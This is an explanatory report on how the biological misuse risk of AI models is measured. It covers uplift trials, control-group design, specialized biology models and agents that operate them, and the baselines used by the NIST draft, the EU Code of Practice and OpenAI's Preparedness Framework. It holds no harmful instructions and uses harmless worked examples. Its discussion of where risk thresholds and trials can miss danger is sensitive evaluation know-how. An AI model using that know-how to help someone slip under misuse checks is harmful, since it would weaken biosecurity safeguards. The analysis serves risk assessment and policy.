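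Gupta and colleagues applied the rule to an unreleased model in a trial with 527 participants, about 140 of them in the biology part. Specialists graded the participants' plans without knowing which had involved the model. In biology, the model provided no material uplift over what people achieved using a search engine. Yet the specialists judged its instruction to be of expert level in 19 percent of the biology cases, above the 10 percent that the framework treats as a warning sign. An evaluator who looked only at the quality of the model's advice might have concluded that it was dangerous. Only the radiological part of the trial showed material uplift, and the developer, Amazon, changed the model and retested it before release.

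A rise from 1 to 4 successes in 100 attempts would fall below the rule's threshold, although four times as many successes would matter a great deal for an attack that could kill many people. The comparison for revised plans also has no proper control group, because everyone who revised a plan on the second day had the model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from another day's work. This flaw can't produce a finding of material uplift by itself, because the rule also requires a gain in the other comparison.

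### What the control groups could use

The rules for an "internet only" group differ between trials. Active Site's control group could use search engines, video sites, scientific databases and online textbooks. Participants could read forums and social media but not post, and the team blocked email, messaging and chat rooms. It also blocked every AI tool it knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. Compliance seems to have been good. In a final survey, four of the 76 people said they had occasionally used AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

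Zhang and colleagues also allowed ordinary searches and other sources of information, and told participants how to avoid AI summaries. The platform recorded every request to its own models, but the team could not rule out that someone used a model elsewhere. Both trials compared the models with using the internet without AI, which fewer and fewer people do. Like the cyberattack estimates, they measure what AI adds in total rather than what one more model would add.

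None of these trials reports separate results for people who used specialized biology software. Active Site's list of permitted resources neither includes nor explicitly excludes such software. Participants worked on Chromebooks, which would have limited them mostly to programs that run in a browser, and monitoring software recorded which applications and websites they used. The DNA task included comparing sequences, which people normally do with a program, so some participants in both groups probably used a free one. Hong and colleagues analyzed whether success correlated with YouTube searches and use of the models, but didn't analyze the use of biology software.

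The rules that Zhang and colleagues describe for their control group don't mention it either. Gupta and colleagues' definition of uplift covers all public tools, but their control group had only a search engine. A novice could in principle have used the search engine to find specialized tools, but that would depend on knowing that such tools exist.

Critics of Active Site's design say that a real attacker would read, but would also ask questions on forums, write to people who know more, and use any software that helped. They propose giving both groups every realistic tool and only one group the language models. The models would still be the only difference between the groups, so the trial would isolate their effect just as well.

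The measured uplift could then move in either direction. Suppose 7 percent of people succeed with a read-only internet and 10 percent succeed when they also have models. If advice from strangers raised those rates to 12 and 13 percent, the uplift would shrink from 3 points to 1, because the advice would provide much of the same help as the models. The uplift might instead grow if people with models asked strangers better questions and made better use of the answers.

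There are still good reasons for the simpler design. Hong and colleagues blocked posting and messaging to prevent live help from outside. One knowledgeable stranger could help a participant finish a difficult task, and when only four or five people in each group finish, one or two such cases could decide the result. The stranger might also be using a language model. A fixed set of resources is easier to reproduce when researchers repeat a trial with newer models, as Active Site hopes to do. Few ethics boards would want participants to ask the public for help with tasks chosen because they resemble steps toward a weapon.

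Anthropic's more basic reason is that a model should be compared with the "most easily accessible alternative", which for most people is the internet. This is reasonable if the worry is a lone beginner, but less so if it is a group with money and some training, whose most accessible alternative may be a colleague or a specialized program.

### Testing people with some expertise

The other common criticism is that the participants are novices. Beginners often can't tell a good answer from a bad one or work out what to ask next, whereas someone with partial training can. On this view, a model that is about to become dangerous will help trained people first, and a trial of novices will detect the danger late. Past attackers also weren't typical novices. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and the deadly letters sent in the United States in 2001 probably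 came from a government biodefense researcher.

One reply is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass deaths, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people, but its 200,000 or so biology PhDs would include only 0.2 on average. This arithmetic assumes that biologists are as likely as anyone else to want this. It also leaves out skill, and a trained person's chance of success might be thousands of times higher than a novice's.

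The practical reason for testing novices is that they are easier to find and compare than experts. Active Site could recruit 153 people who all knew very little. Experts range from a biologist two years out of graduate school to a professor with twenty years in the laboratory, so in a small trial, chance could easily put more of the strongest people in one group. A crossover design avoids this problem. Each person does one task with the model and another of similar difficulty without it, with half of them using the model first, so each participant serves as their own control. Zhang and colleagues' ten novices similarly switched between the two conditions from task to task.

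Written trials with experts already exist. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more on average than students, although neither gain was clearly different from zero. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic with 33 participants, PhD-level biologists scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was significant, though no plan was fully viable. The ratio of 1.7 is smaller than the 2.53 in Anthropic's earlier trial, but the gain of 0.27 is large. Because the experts' control group averaged 0.37, no model could have produced a ratio above 2.7.

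No comparable laboratory trial with experienced biologists seems to have been published. Active Site says its method could extend to PhD students, and to biological design tools as well as chatbots.

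## Specialized biology models and estimates of misuse risk

The trials with novices compared chatbots with the internet. Biologists also use AI models trained on biological data such as protein structures and DNA sequences. These models complicate estimates of misuse risk because they could add risk of their own and because many are already available, which makes them part of the baseline for a new chatbot.

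### Wider access and a higher ceiling

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that language models and specialized biology models pose different risks. Language models make existing knowledge easier to find and apply, so they mainly widen the range of people who could attempt harm. Biological design tools, Sandbrink's term for models that help design proteins or other biological agents, could make the worst possible harm more severe, mostly by extending what skilled and well-funded groups can achieve. Sandbrink separates the two by their training data, so a network built like a language model but trained on genetic sequences counts as a design tool.

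Sandbrink illustrated this with a diagram of what different actors can do, from individuals to state programs. In the diagram, language models increase the capabilities of all actors but barely raise the maximum, while design tools raise the maximum. With both, the maximum rises and many more people can reach it. The curves are illustrative and not based on data. Sandbrink acknowledged that the design tools of 2023 could create only proteins with fairly simple, single functions. The evidence on language models was also thin. In one exercise Sandbrink cited, students used chatbots to gather information, but there was no comparison group using only a search engine. Sandbrink thought such a group would probably have learned less.

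Experts still distinguish between language models and specialized tools. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that some participants at a policy roundtable stressed that language models make knowledge more accessible, and others that specialized tools may extend what sophisticated actors can do.

In the formula Murray and colleagues used for cyberattacks, wider access mainly increases the number of attackers and their chance of success, while a higher ceiling increases the damage per success. Suppose a language model raises the number of attackers from 100 to 150, and a specialized model raises the damage each one can do by half. Expected damage doubles if only the original 100 can use the specialized model, and rises to 2.25 times its original level if the 50 new attackers can use it too. The combined effect therefore depends on whether the people who gain access through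 the language model can also use the specialized one.

### Agents that operate specialized models

For a long time, most novices could not use specialized biology tools effectively. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead thought novices were unlikely to succeed with them because they lacked the scientific knowledge and programming skills. But Halstead also foresaw that a general model could take a request in plain language, run the right program and explain the result. General models at the time were not yet good enough at this to make a novice capable.

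Agents have since improved, and developers have added chat interfaces to some biological software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that general-purpose agents can now operate specialized tools, but that there is little research on how much more accessible this makes the tools. Some biological models can also be adapted to so many scientific tasks that they meet the report's definition of general-purpose AI.

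*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, published on July 31, 2026, addresses this combination. It is a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop leading general models. The brief keeps Sandbrink's two categories of risk but, unlike Sandbrink, does not assign one to each kind of model. An agent may lower barriers by helping people choose a tool, run it and interpret its output, which requires no advance in biology. It may also raise the ceiling of harm by helping experts coordinate several tools. The Forum warns that the combined capabilities may be "not readily apparent when either is evaluated in isolation", and calls on evaluators to test agents and biological tools together.

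The brief is explicitly preliminary, drawing on conversations with experts and reporting no measurements of its own. The most direct evidence it cites is a RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven language model agents and found that they could perform initial interactions with such tools. The team says that separate, targeted tests are needed to assess whether the agents can design anything. Getting a program to run is an early step and does not show that an agent can produce a sound design with it.

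OpenAI's protein experiment shows how hard it is to assign credit when GPT-6.2 is combined with specialized models. GPT-6.2 produced the designs, and specialized models wrote the sequences and filtered the candidates. If evaluators can't separate these contributions to a successful design, they will also struggle to estimate how much risk each model adds.

### When both groups have the tools

A harmless example shows how much the choice of control group can matter. Suppose participants have to plan a small telescope, choosing the mirrors and the distances between them to get a sharp image. With the internet alone, 10 percent produce a plan that would work. Adding a general model raises this to 30 percent. Adding optical design software instead of the general model raises it to 25 percent.

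The usual trial compares the first two groups, which gives an uplift of 20 percentage points. But anyone serious about building a telescope would probably use the software as well. Under the design that Active Site's critics propose, both groups would have the software, and the control group would score 25 percent. The first three figures don't determine the other group's score, which could be almost anything.

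| Success with the model and the software | What the model adds when everyone has the software | What the software adds when everyone has the model |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 45% | 20 points | 15 points |
| 60% | 35 points | 30 points |

In the first row, the model and the software are largely substitutes. Perhaps both help people avoid the same mistake in placing the mirrors, so using both adds little. In the last row, they are complements. The model might explain how to enter a design into the software and what the warnings mean, so that people who would have given up get a usable result.

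The middle row applies the additive baseline from the gene experiments to people, starting at 10 percent and adding 20 points for the model and 15 for the software. This is the only case in which the usual trial, which leaves out the software, gives the right uplift for someone who has it. If the model and the software are substitutes, the trial makes the model look twice as helpful as it is. If they are complements, the trial misses almost half of the model's effect.

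Uplift can look different when measured as a ratio. In the usual trial, the model triples the success rate. When both groups have the software, the model multiplies the success rate by 1.4 in the first row and 2.4 in the last. In the last row, the usual trial's estimate of uplift is therefore too low in percentage points but too high as a ratio. An evaluator who reported only the ratio would conclude that the software had made the model less important.

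The last column of the table applies to evaluations of specialized models. The software adds 15 points over the internet alone, but it might add 5 or 30 once everybody has a capable chatbot. An assessment that tests a biological AI model without a chatbot can therefore be wrong for the same reason as a chatbot trial that leaves out the specialized tools.

Whether the tools are substitutes or complements could depend on who takes part. Beginners who can't run the software gain little from it alone, but might gain a great deal from an agent that runs it for them. An optical engineer who uses it every day already gets most of what it offers. The trials of novices with an ordinary internet connection can't show whether the tools are substitutes or complements for either group.

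Measuring all four conditions would take many participants. If Active Site's 153 participants were split equally among four groups, the margin of error on the difference between the combined effect and the additive prediction would be about plus or minus 27 points. In the last row of the table, that difference is only 15 points, and a study would need about 1,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Giving everyone the software and randomly assigning only the model would require fewer people. About 30 in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 25 to 60 percent, although detecting a rise from 25 to 35 percent would take several hundred in total.

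Even a large trial of this kind would measure only part of the risk, because it would count the plans that worked without measuring how good they were. If the software let a few experts design a far better telescope than anyone had built before, the success rate might not change at all. Uplift on a fixed task mostly measures how many more people can do that task, so evaluators need other evidence to judge whether a specialized model improves the best result experts can achieve.

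### What the disagreement is about

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the public evidence on both kinds of model and found it thin. They identified four studies of people planning with language models: the student exercise Sandbrink cited, the inconclusive 2024 trials by RAND and OpenAI, and one by Anthropic that reported "minor uplift" without saying whether it was significant. The same contractor was involved in three of the four. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet.

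They also judged the immediate risk from biological AI models to be limited. The models still had clear shortcomings in their intended uses, such as drug design, and the data needed to improve them was expensive to produce and often proprietary. Yet they recommended paying more attention to models built for biology and less to general models as a class, partly because general models were having trouble outperforming specialized ones in medicine. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain of steps from intention to harm, including access to materials, skills and laboratories, because a model that helps with one step may not change the outcome. They also asked that studies report how much risk a model adds relative to existing tools, "including the internet".

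Part of this review is out of date. Later trials, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, found substantial gains on written and computer-based tasks, although Hong and colleagues found no clear gain on their main laboratory measure. Changes in what general models can do may matter more. Peppin and colleagues thought that language models were unlikely to present a risk if they lacked specialized biological data or capabilities and could not interact with the other steps in the chain. An agent that operates specialized software does not fit that description well. They limited their findings to the present and said that dismissing the possibility of future risk "would be irresponsible".

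People who worry most about language models being combined with biological models think that testing the two separately misses the main danger. Halstead thinks that some specialized models could pose greater risks than chatbots, because they might produce knowledge that no expert has yet. If general models then make them usable by more people, the effects multiply, as in the example with the 50 newcomers. This argument holds only if agents can do useful design work with the tools for people who could not do it themselves, and if enough of the resulting designs work outside the computer. Lee and colleagues' results are a first step toward showing that agents can do such work, but they provide little evidence about whether the designs would work outside the computer.

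A third group of researchers thinks that physical skill and materials matter more than either kind of model. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a 2025 report from the US National Academies, found that specialized models help most with generating ideas and designs, and do not necessarily make it easier to turn a design into a physical product. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* similarly points out that somebody has to make and evaluate a design to know whether it has practical value. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a 2026 position paper, says that agents are increasingly good at planning and at coordinating software or robots, but still struggle with hands-on laboratory work and ambiguous physical feedback. The paper concludes that agents do not lower barriers equally for everyone. Someone with a well-equipped laboratory and trained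 staff could presumably make more use of a good plan.

How much a physical bottleneck limits the risk depends on who has which skills. Building the telescope also requires grinding a mirror by hand. Suppose only 2 percent of beginners can do that well enough. If planning skill and grinding skill are unrelated, and 10 percent of beginners can plan successfully with the internet alone, then 0.2 percent finish a telescope. With a model and software that raise successful planning to 60 percent, 1.2 percent finish. The bottleneck keeps that share low, but it is still six times the share with the internet alone.

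Suppose instead that the 2 percent who can grind a mirror are all experienced hobbyists who would have produced a good plan anyway. Then 2 percent finish with or without the model, and better planning adds nothing. Those who emphasize physical skill have the strongest case if the real situation is like this one. The concern about the combination depends on there being people who have the practical skills but lack the knowledge to plan. Peppin and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30,000 people worldwide have the relevant skills and access to materials. It is unknown how many of them are held back by planning or design, and trials with novices provide little evidence about this.

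The National Academies committee expects that better automated laboratories may make designs easier to build and test, which could shrink this bottleneck. The current importance of manual skill is therefore a weak basis for predictions about later systems.

### What has been measured

The National Academies committee assessed what biological AI models make possible beyond what could be done without them, and called this difference ΔAI. It judged that the models available in early 2025 could design relatively simple molecules, including harmful ones, but that the resulting threats would probably be local. The models had only limited ability to modify existing infectious agents, and none could design a completely new virus. The committee attributed much of these limits to a lack of suitable training data.

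Its last finding needs an update, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a later experiment in which researchers used a biological model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch. This shows that a claim about what no model can do may be out of date within a year. The virus infects bacteria, not people, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could do the same for a human disease.

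RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined a larger set of models for their Global Risk Index. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 of 57 advanced tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that the tools warranted a case-by-case follow-up. Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source, according to the percentages in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The baseline for any new model should include freely available tools like these.

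The index covers tools chosen because they were among the most advanced, so 13 out of 57 is not an estimate for biological AI models in general. Halstead thinks most biological AI models present limited risk. A "Red" rating indicates that a tool has worrying capabilities and is accessible. It doesn't measure uplift, meaning how many more people would succeed at a task with the tool. RAND describes existing assessments of this kind as mostly static and descriptive, and is building an observatory that will update them continuously.

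Developers of specialized biology models rarely report assessing or testing them for misuse risk. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including the leading general language models. Only 2.5 percent had a documented risk assessment, and 60 percent of those were general language models. Only 2.3 percent reported a test of whether the model could perform a risk-relevant task, and 68 percent of those were general language models. That leaves about 12 other models with a risk assessment and about 9 with a test, out of more than a thousand. Epoch AI annotated most of the entries with AI assistance alone, so the exact numbers may be slightly off. Many of the untested models probably didn't need a test, but the data can't show which ones did.

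In *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, Aharony (2026) similarly complains that catalogs can record a model's size and whether anyone can download it, but not necessarily what it enables people to do. Size is an especially poor proxy for this because larger biological models do not consistently outperform smaller ones. The large cell models that lost to linear baselines are an example. Aharony also gives reasons the missing research might not matter much. General models may learn to reason about biological sequences directly and make the specialized ones irrelevant, or laboratory skill may be the real obstacle.

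The least studied quantity is the success rate of people who have both a general model and specialized tools. None of the trials with novices reported it, and studies of biological models have mostly examined the models without users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evaluations generally assess individual tools, although real work might involve several AI systems, so it is unclear whether the evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

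Some of this is difficult to measure safely. Halstead explains that a test of a chatbot usually checks whether it can pass on dangerous knowledge that experts already have, while a test of a biological model might create new dangerous knowledge, and confirming the result could require an even more dangerous experiment. Halstead therefore recommends starting with reviews of published research, which are much safer. But a review can find only capabilities that somebody has already demonstrated and published, and it can't compare people who have a tool with people who don't.

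Researchers could instead use harmless tasks to study questions about access. For example, they could ask people to design an enzyme that works in cold water, give everyone the specialized software, and assign a general agent to half of them at random. A laboratory could then make the designs and count how many worked. The result would show whether an agent helps people who already have the specialized tools and, if some participants were trained biologists, whether it helps them more or less than beginners. However, biological models do best where data is plentiful, and the National Academies committee found that data on the most worrying properties of viruses is scarce, so success on a well-studied enzyme task could overstate what the agent and software can do with viruses.

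## What official guidance and company policies compare a model with

In most of the studies so far, researchers chose the comparison themselves. A developer deciding whether to release a model also has written rules to consider, some official and some its own. They differ on whether to compare the model with the internet, existing software, other models, or whatever was available in a particular year.

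### The NIST draft

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) is a set of voluntary guidelines from the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST published this second draft in January 2025 and invited comments until March 15 of that year (*Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*). No final version seems to have appeared.

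The draft covers only marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds. NIST advises developers to measure this risk by comparing the model with what attackers can already use, including existing models and other digital tools. NIST also warns that bad actors may already have tools that work better for them than a foundation model, and that controls on physical materials may affect the actual risk much more than the model does.

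NIST's guidelines apply to models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across many contexts. NIST acknowledges that people can also misuse smaller, domain-specific models, but the guidelines don't cover them. A protein design program can therefore be part of the baseline for a chatbot even though the guidelines don't require anyone to assess the program itself.

Both general and narrow models can meet the guidance's size requirement. In comments on NIST's first draft that were also titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that developers had released at least 180 models of the required size, about 60 of them narrow, such as models trained only on biological sequences. They asked NIST to say that parts of the guidance might also suit biological design tools. NIST's second draft still left such tools out,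 but its appendix on chemistry and biology lists abilities of a general model that developers could measure, including operating specialized models or directing a person who does.

The same appendix has the clearest advice on baselines. NIST suggests comparing a model's help with current resources, such as the internet and bioinformatics software, and with the performance of experts who have all the relevant tools. This is a stronger baseline than the internet-only control groups in the trials with novices. NIST also points out that the baseline depends on the attacker, since a professional laboratory may already be able to do what a beginner can't. It concedes that new abilities, especially in biological design, are hard to assess because there may be nothing to compare them with.

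For developers with little money, NIST suggests comparing the new model with one that is already in wide use and better understood. In its example, laboratory trials have shown that model A gives substantial uplift, and model B scores much lower than A on written questions about laboratory problems. B's developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable. That conclusion depends on written answers being a good guide to laboratory results, which the biology trials give some reason to doubt. It also depends on how dangerous A is, because B could be much less helpful than A and still help an attacker a great deal.

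In the appendix on cyberattacks, NIST recommends looking for steps where a model would give attackers more than their existing software does. It also gives a simple way to turn saved time into extra attacks, which can be written as:

attacks with the model ÷ attacks without it = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time saved)

If a model takes over a task that uses 20 percent of an attacker's time, the attacker can make 1.25 times as many attacks (1/0.8). The marginal risk is then a quarter of the harm that such attacks already cause. NIST cautions that the real effect could be smaller, because each extra target may be harder to break into, or larger, because faster attacks may attract more attackers.

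The 20 percent has to be measured with attackers using the tools they already have. Suppose an operation takes 100 hours by hand, 20 of them on this task, and ordinary software has already cut those 20 hours to 5. The operation now takes 85 hours, and a model that removes the last 5 brings it down to 80. That allows about 6 percent more attacks in the same time, whereas a comparison with work done by hand would suggest 25 percent.

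### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's code relies more on comparisons between models. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published the code on July 10, 2025, and its page still presents that version. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list of signatories.

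The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced general models. Developers must define risk levels by what a model can do, and decide in advance how they will judge whether the risk is acceptable. A level defined this way doesn't change when a competitor releases a better model. However, the chapter describes biological and cyber risks partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", without specifying the baseline, which could be the internet, specialized software or last year's chatbot.

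The reference point is much clearer in the rules for a "similarly safe or safer" model. A developer can treat a new model this way, for a given risk, if it meets several conditions in comparison with a "safe reference model":

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on quick tests of general ability and of abilities related to the risk. The developer may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
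- No known difference in abilities, behavior or safeguards would materially raise the risk.

The developer then doesn't need outside experts to evaluate the new model for that risk, and may not have to publish a summary of its safety report. A talk titled *The EU Code of Practice* uses Anthropic's models as an example. If Anthropic has shown that its larger model, Opus, is safe, it can apply similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet and rely on the comparison.

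A developer must know the reference model well enough to have done the full risk assessment itself, which in practice mostly limits it to its own models. The reference must also have passed a full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025. An older model can count as safe without the full process if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

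These rules could allow capability to rise through a series of small increases, because a model slightly more capable than its reference can become the next reference after a full assessment. The fixed levels of risk limit this, since each full assessment has to consider whether the model has reached one of them, however small the latest increase was.

Under a different rule, which covers theft, developers don't have to follow the chapter's security measures for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But the downloadable model doesn't have to be safe, so even a dangerous one would remove the duty to protect weaker models.

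### Company frameworks

OpenAI compares models with a baseline from a fixed year in some thresholds of its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company looks for and what it does when a model has them. The ailabwatch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes two thresholds from the April 2025 version. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". In AI research, a model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

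The 2021 date is before ChatGPT's release, so the baseline includes almost nothing that a novice today would call an AI chatbot. But "tools" covers more than the internet, so the baseline, read literally, includes any specialized biology software that existed in 2021 and excludes later programs such as RFdiffusion.

The framework uses a fixed date to help decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, but a comparison with competitors can later weaken them. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab*, 2025). It would first confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even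 a model with "critical" risk, the highest level, if a competitor had already released a similar one.

Even the choice of risks to track involves a comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria an ability must meet to be tracked, including that the danger be new. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May for the EU code and a new California law, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

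Other companies have similar policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework, all updated in 2025. Anthropic and Google also accepted the EU code's rules for comparing models when they signed it. In its biology trials, Anthropic has compared its models with the internet.

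| Text | Decision | Reference point |
|---|---|---|
| NIST draft | How much misuse risk a model adds | Existing models and other digital tools |
| NIST draft, biology appendix | How much a model helps | The internet, bioinformatics software and experts |
| EU code | Whether a model needs outside evaluators | An assessed model, or one from before July 2025 |
| EU code | Whether to protect a model from theft | The models anybody can download |
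| OpenAI | Whether help with biology or chemistry is "High" | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI | Whether to relax safeguards | A competitor's released system |

A model could pass one of these comparisons and fail another. For example, if it helps a beginner no more than today's best free model, but far more than the tools of 2021, it adds little risk by the first standard but may still be rated "High" under OpenAI's.

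### The case for marginal risk

Some of the researchers who argued for marginal risk also commented on the first draft of the NIST guidelines. Four researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy asked NIST to base its advice about releases on the risk a model adds beyond already-released models and existing technology (Princeton CITP, 2024). For biology, this means comparing a language model with what people can find through search engines and Wikipedia. NIST emphasized marginal risk more in the second draft, but it had received comments from more than 70 experts and didn't attribute the change to any one of them.

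If people can already do something harmful without the model, withholding it won't stop them, but it will deprive everyone else of the benefits. The Princeton researchers therefore recommend considering other measures when the marginal risk is low. A developer could give software companies early access so they can fix flaws before attackers find them, or help social media platforms detect automated accounts.

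Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues make a related argument in their six-step framework, which NIST cites. The framework also covers defenses, so an increase in an attacker's ability matters less if society can easily block the attack. The framework does not always support releasing a model, as their finding on sexual images shows.

According to the Princeton comment, attackers can improve an old model by building better software around it or letting it make many more attempts, and this may help them about as much as a new generation of models would. A fair comparison should therefore give the older model the same budget and equipment as the new one, which would make the baseline stronger. Otherwise, some of the apparent increase in risk comes from the extra effort evaluators put into the new model.

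The researchers also want developers to update these assessments as more capable models become openly available. This keeps the comparison realistic but raises the baseline with every release.

### Five small steps

The main objection is the "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases add up to a large one. Suppose 10 percent of people succeed at a harmful task with the tools available in a given year. Five developers then release models one after another, and each raises the success rate by 3 percentage points.

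| Release | Success rate | Increase over the previous release | Ratio to the previous release | Increase over the starting year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13% | 3 points | 1.30 | 3 points |
| Second | 16% | 3 points | 1.23 | 6 points |
| Third | 19% | 3 points | 1.19 | 9 points |
| Fourth | 22% | 3 points | 1.16 | 12 points |
| Fifth | 25% | 3 points | 1.14 | 15 points |

Every developer can truthfully call its own increase small, and measured as a ratio, each increase looks smaller than the last. Yet two and a half times as many people now succeed as in the starting year. A rule that required action at a 10-point increase would apply at the fourth release if evaluators always compared models with the starting year, but would never apply if they compared each model with the previous one.

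Small steps are also hard to detect. A trial would need about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 13 percent. A trial the size of Active Site's, with about 75 people in each group, would fail to detect it more than nine times out of ten. Each of the five developers could therefore run an honest trial and report no significant increase over the previous model. Detecting the whole rise from 10 to 25 percent would take only about 100 people in each group.

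Adding up the results of the five small trials doesn't solve the problem, because their errors add up too. With 75 people in each group, the total would have a margin of error of about 27 points, compared with about 12 for a single trial of the fifth model against the original tools.

A fixed-date baseline like OpenAI's 2021 tools addresses this directly, since the starting point stays at 10 percent however many models come out. But it is less informative about any single release decision. The fourth developer would have to act on a 12-point increase, although its own model contributed only 3 of those points. If it canceled the release, the success rate would stay at 19 percent rather than return to 10. If the fifth developer then released its model anyway, the fourth might have given up its product for very little benefit.

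This objection is weaker against a rule that applies to all developers. If the fourth and fifth developers both had to add safeguards that removed their models' effect, the rate would stay at 19 percent. A government might also be able to require changes to the first three models if people use them through the developers' own servers, but not if people have already downloaded them. The total increase is therefore a better guide for a regulator, while a single company also needs to know what its own release would change.

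The conditions at a fixed date are also hard to recreate. Researchers can block AI tools, as they did in the biology trials, but they can't bring back the websites of 2021 or easily find volunteers who have never used a chatbot. OpenAI's 2024 baseline for its researchers has the same problem, because nobody can now recreate how they worked before the newer tools. The further back the date is, the more evaluators have to rely on old records and estimates.

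A fixed-date comparison can also include progress unrelated to the model. Suppose specialized software released after the starting year would have raised the success rate from 10 to 16 percent by itself. A general model that raises it to 25 percent is 15 points above the old baseline, but only 9 points above what people could already do with that software. The fixed-date comparison therefore works best alongside a comparison with the strongest tools available now. The difference between the two results, 6 points in this case, is the part of the increase that would have happened without the model.

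### gpt-oss and other open models

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models that anyone can download. It judged their risk partly by comparing them with other open models. This is another peer comparison, but OpenAI used it to help decide on a release instead of to rank models.

Comparing a new open model with existing ones is reasonable because, as with cyberattacks, attackers can already download those. In the example above, if the best existing open model raises the success rate to 22 percent and a new one raises it to 23 percent, the new model adds 1 percentage point. A developer who compared the new model only with the internet would report an increase of 13 points, but attackers could get 12 of those points from the existing model.

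But developers can't reverse the decision, and the new model becomes part of the baseline for the next developer. If that developer's model reaches 24 percent, it too adds only 1 point. Using this comparison also means accepting whatever risk earlier open models created, even if their developers never tested them. Fixing the baseline at one date would at least keep that accumulated risk visible.

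Comparing open models only with each other also leaves out specialized software. As in the telescope example, the 1-point increase could be too high or too low for somebody who has that software.
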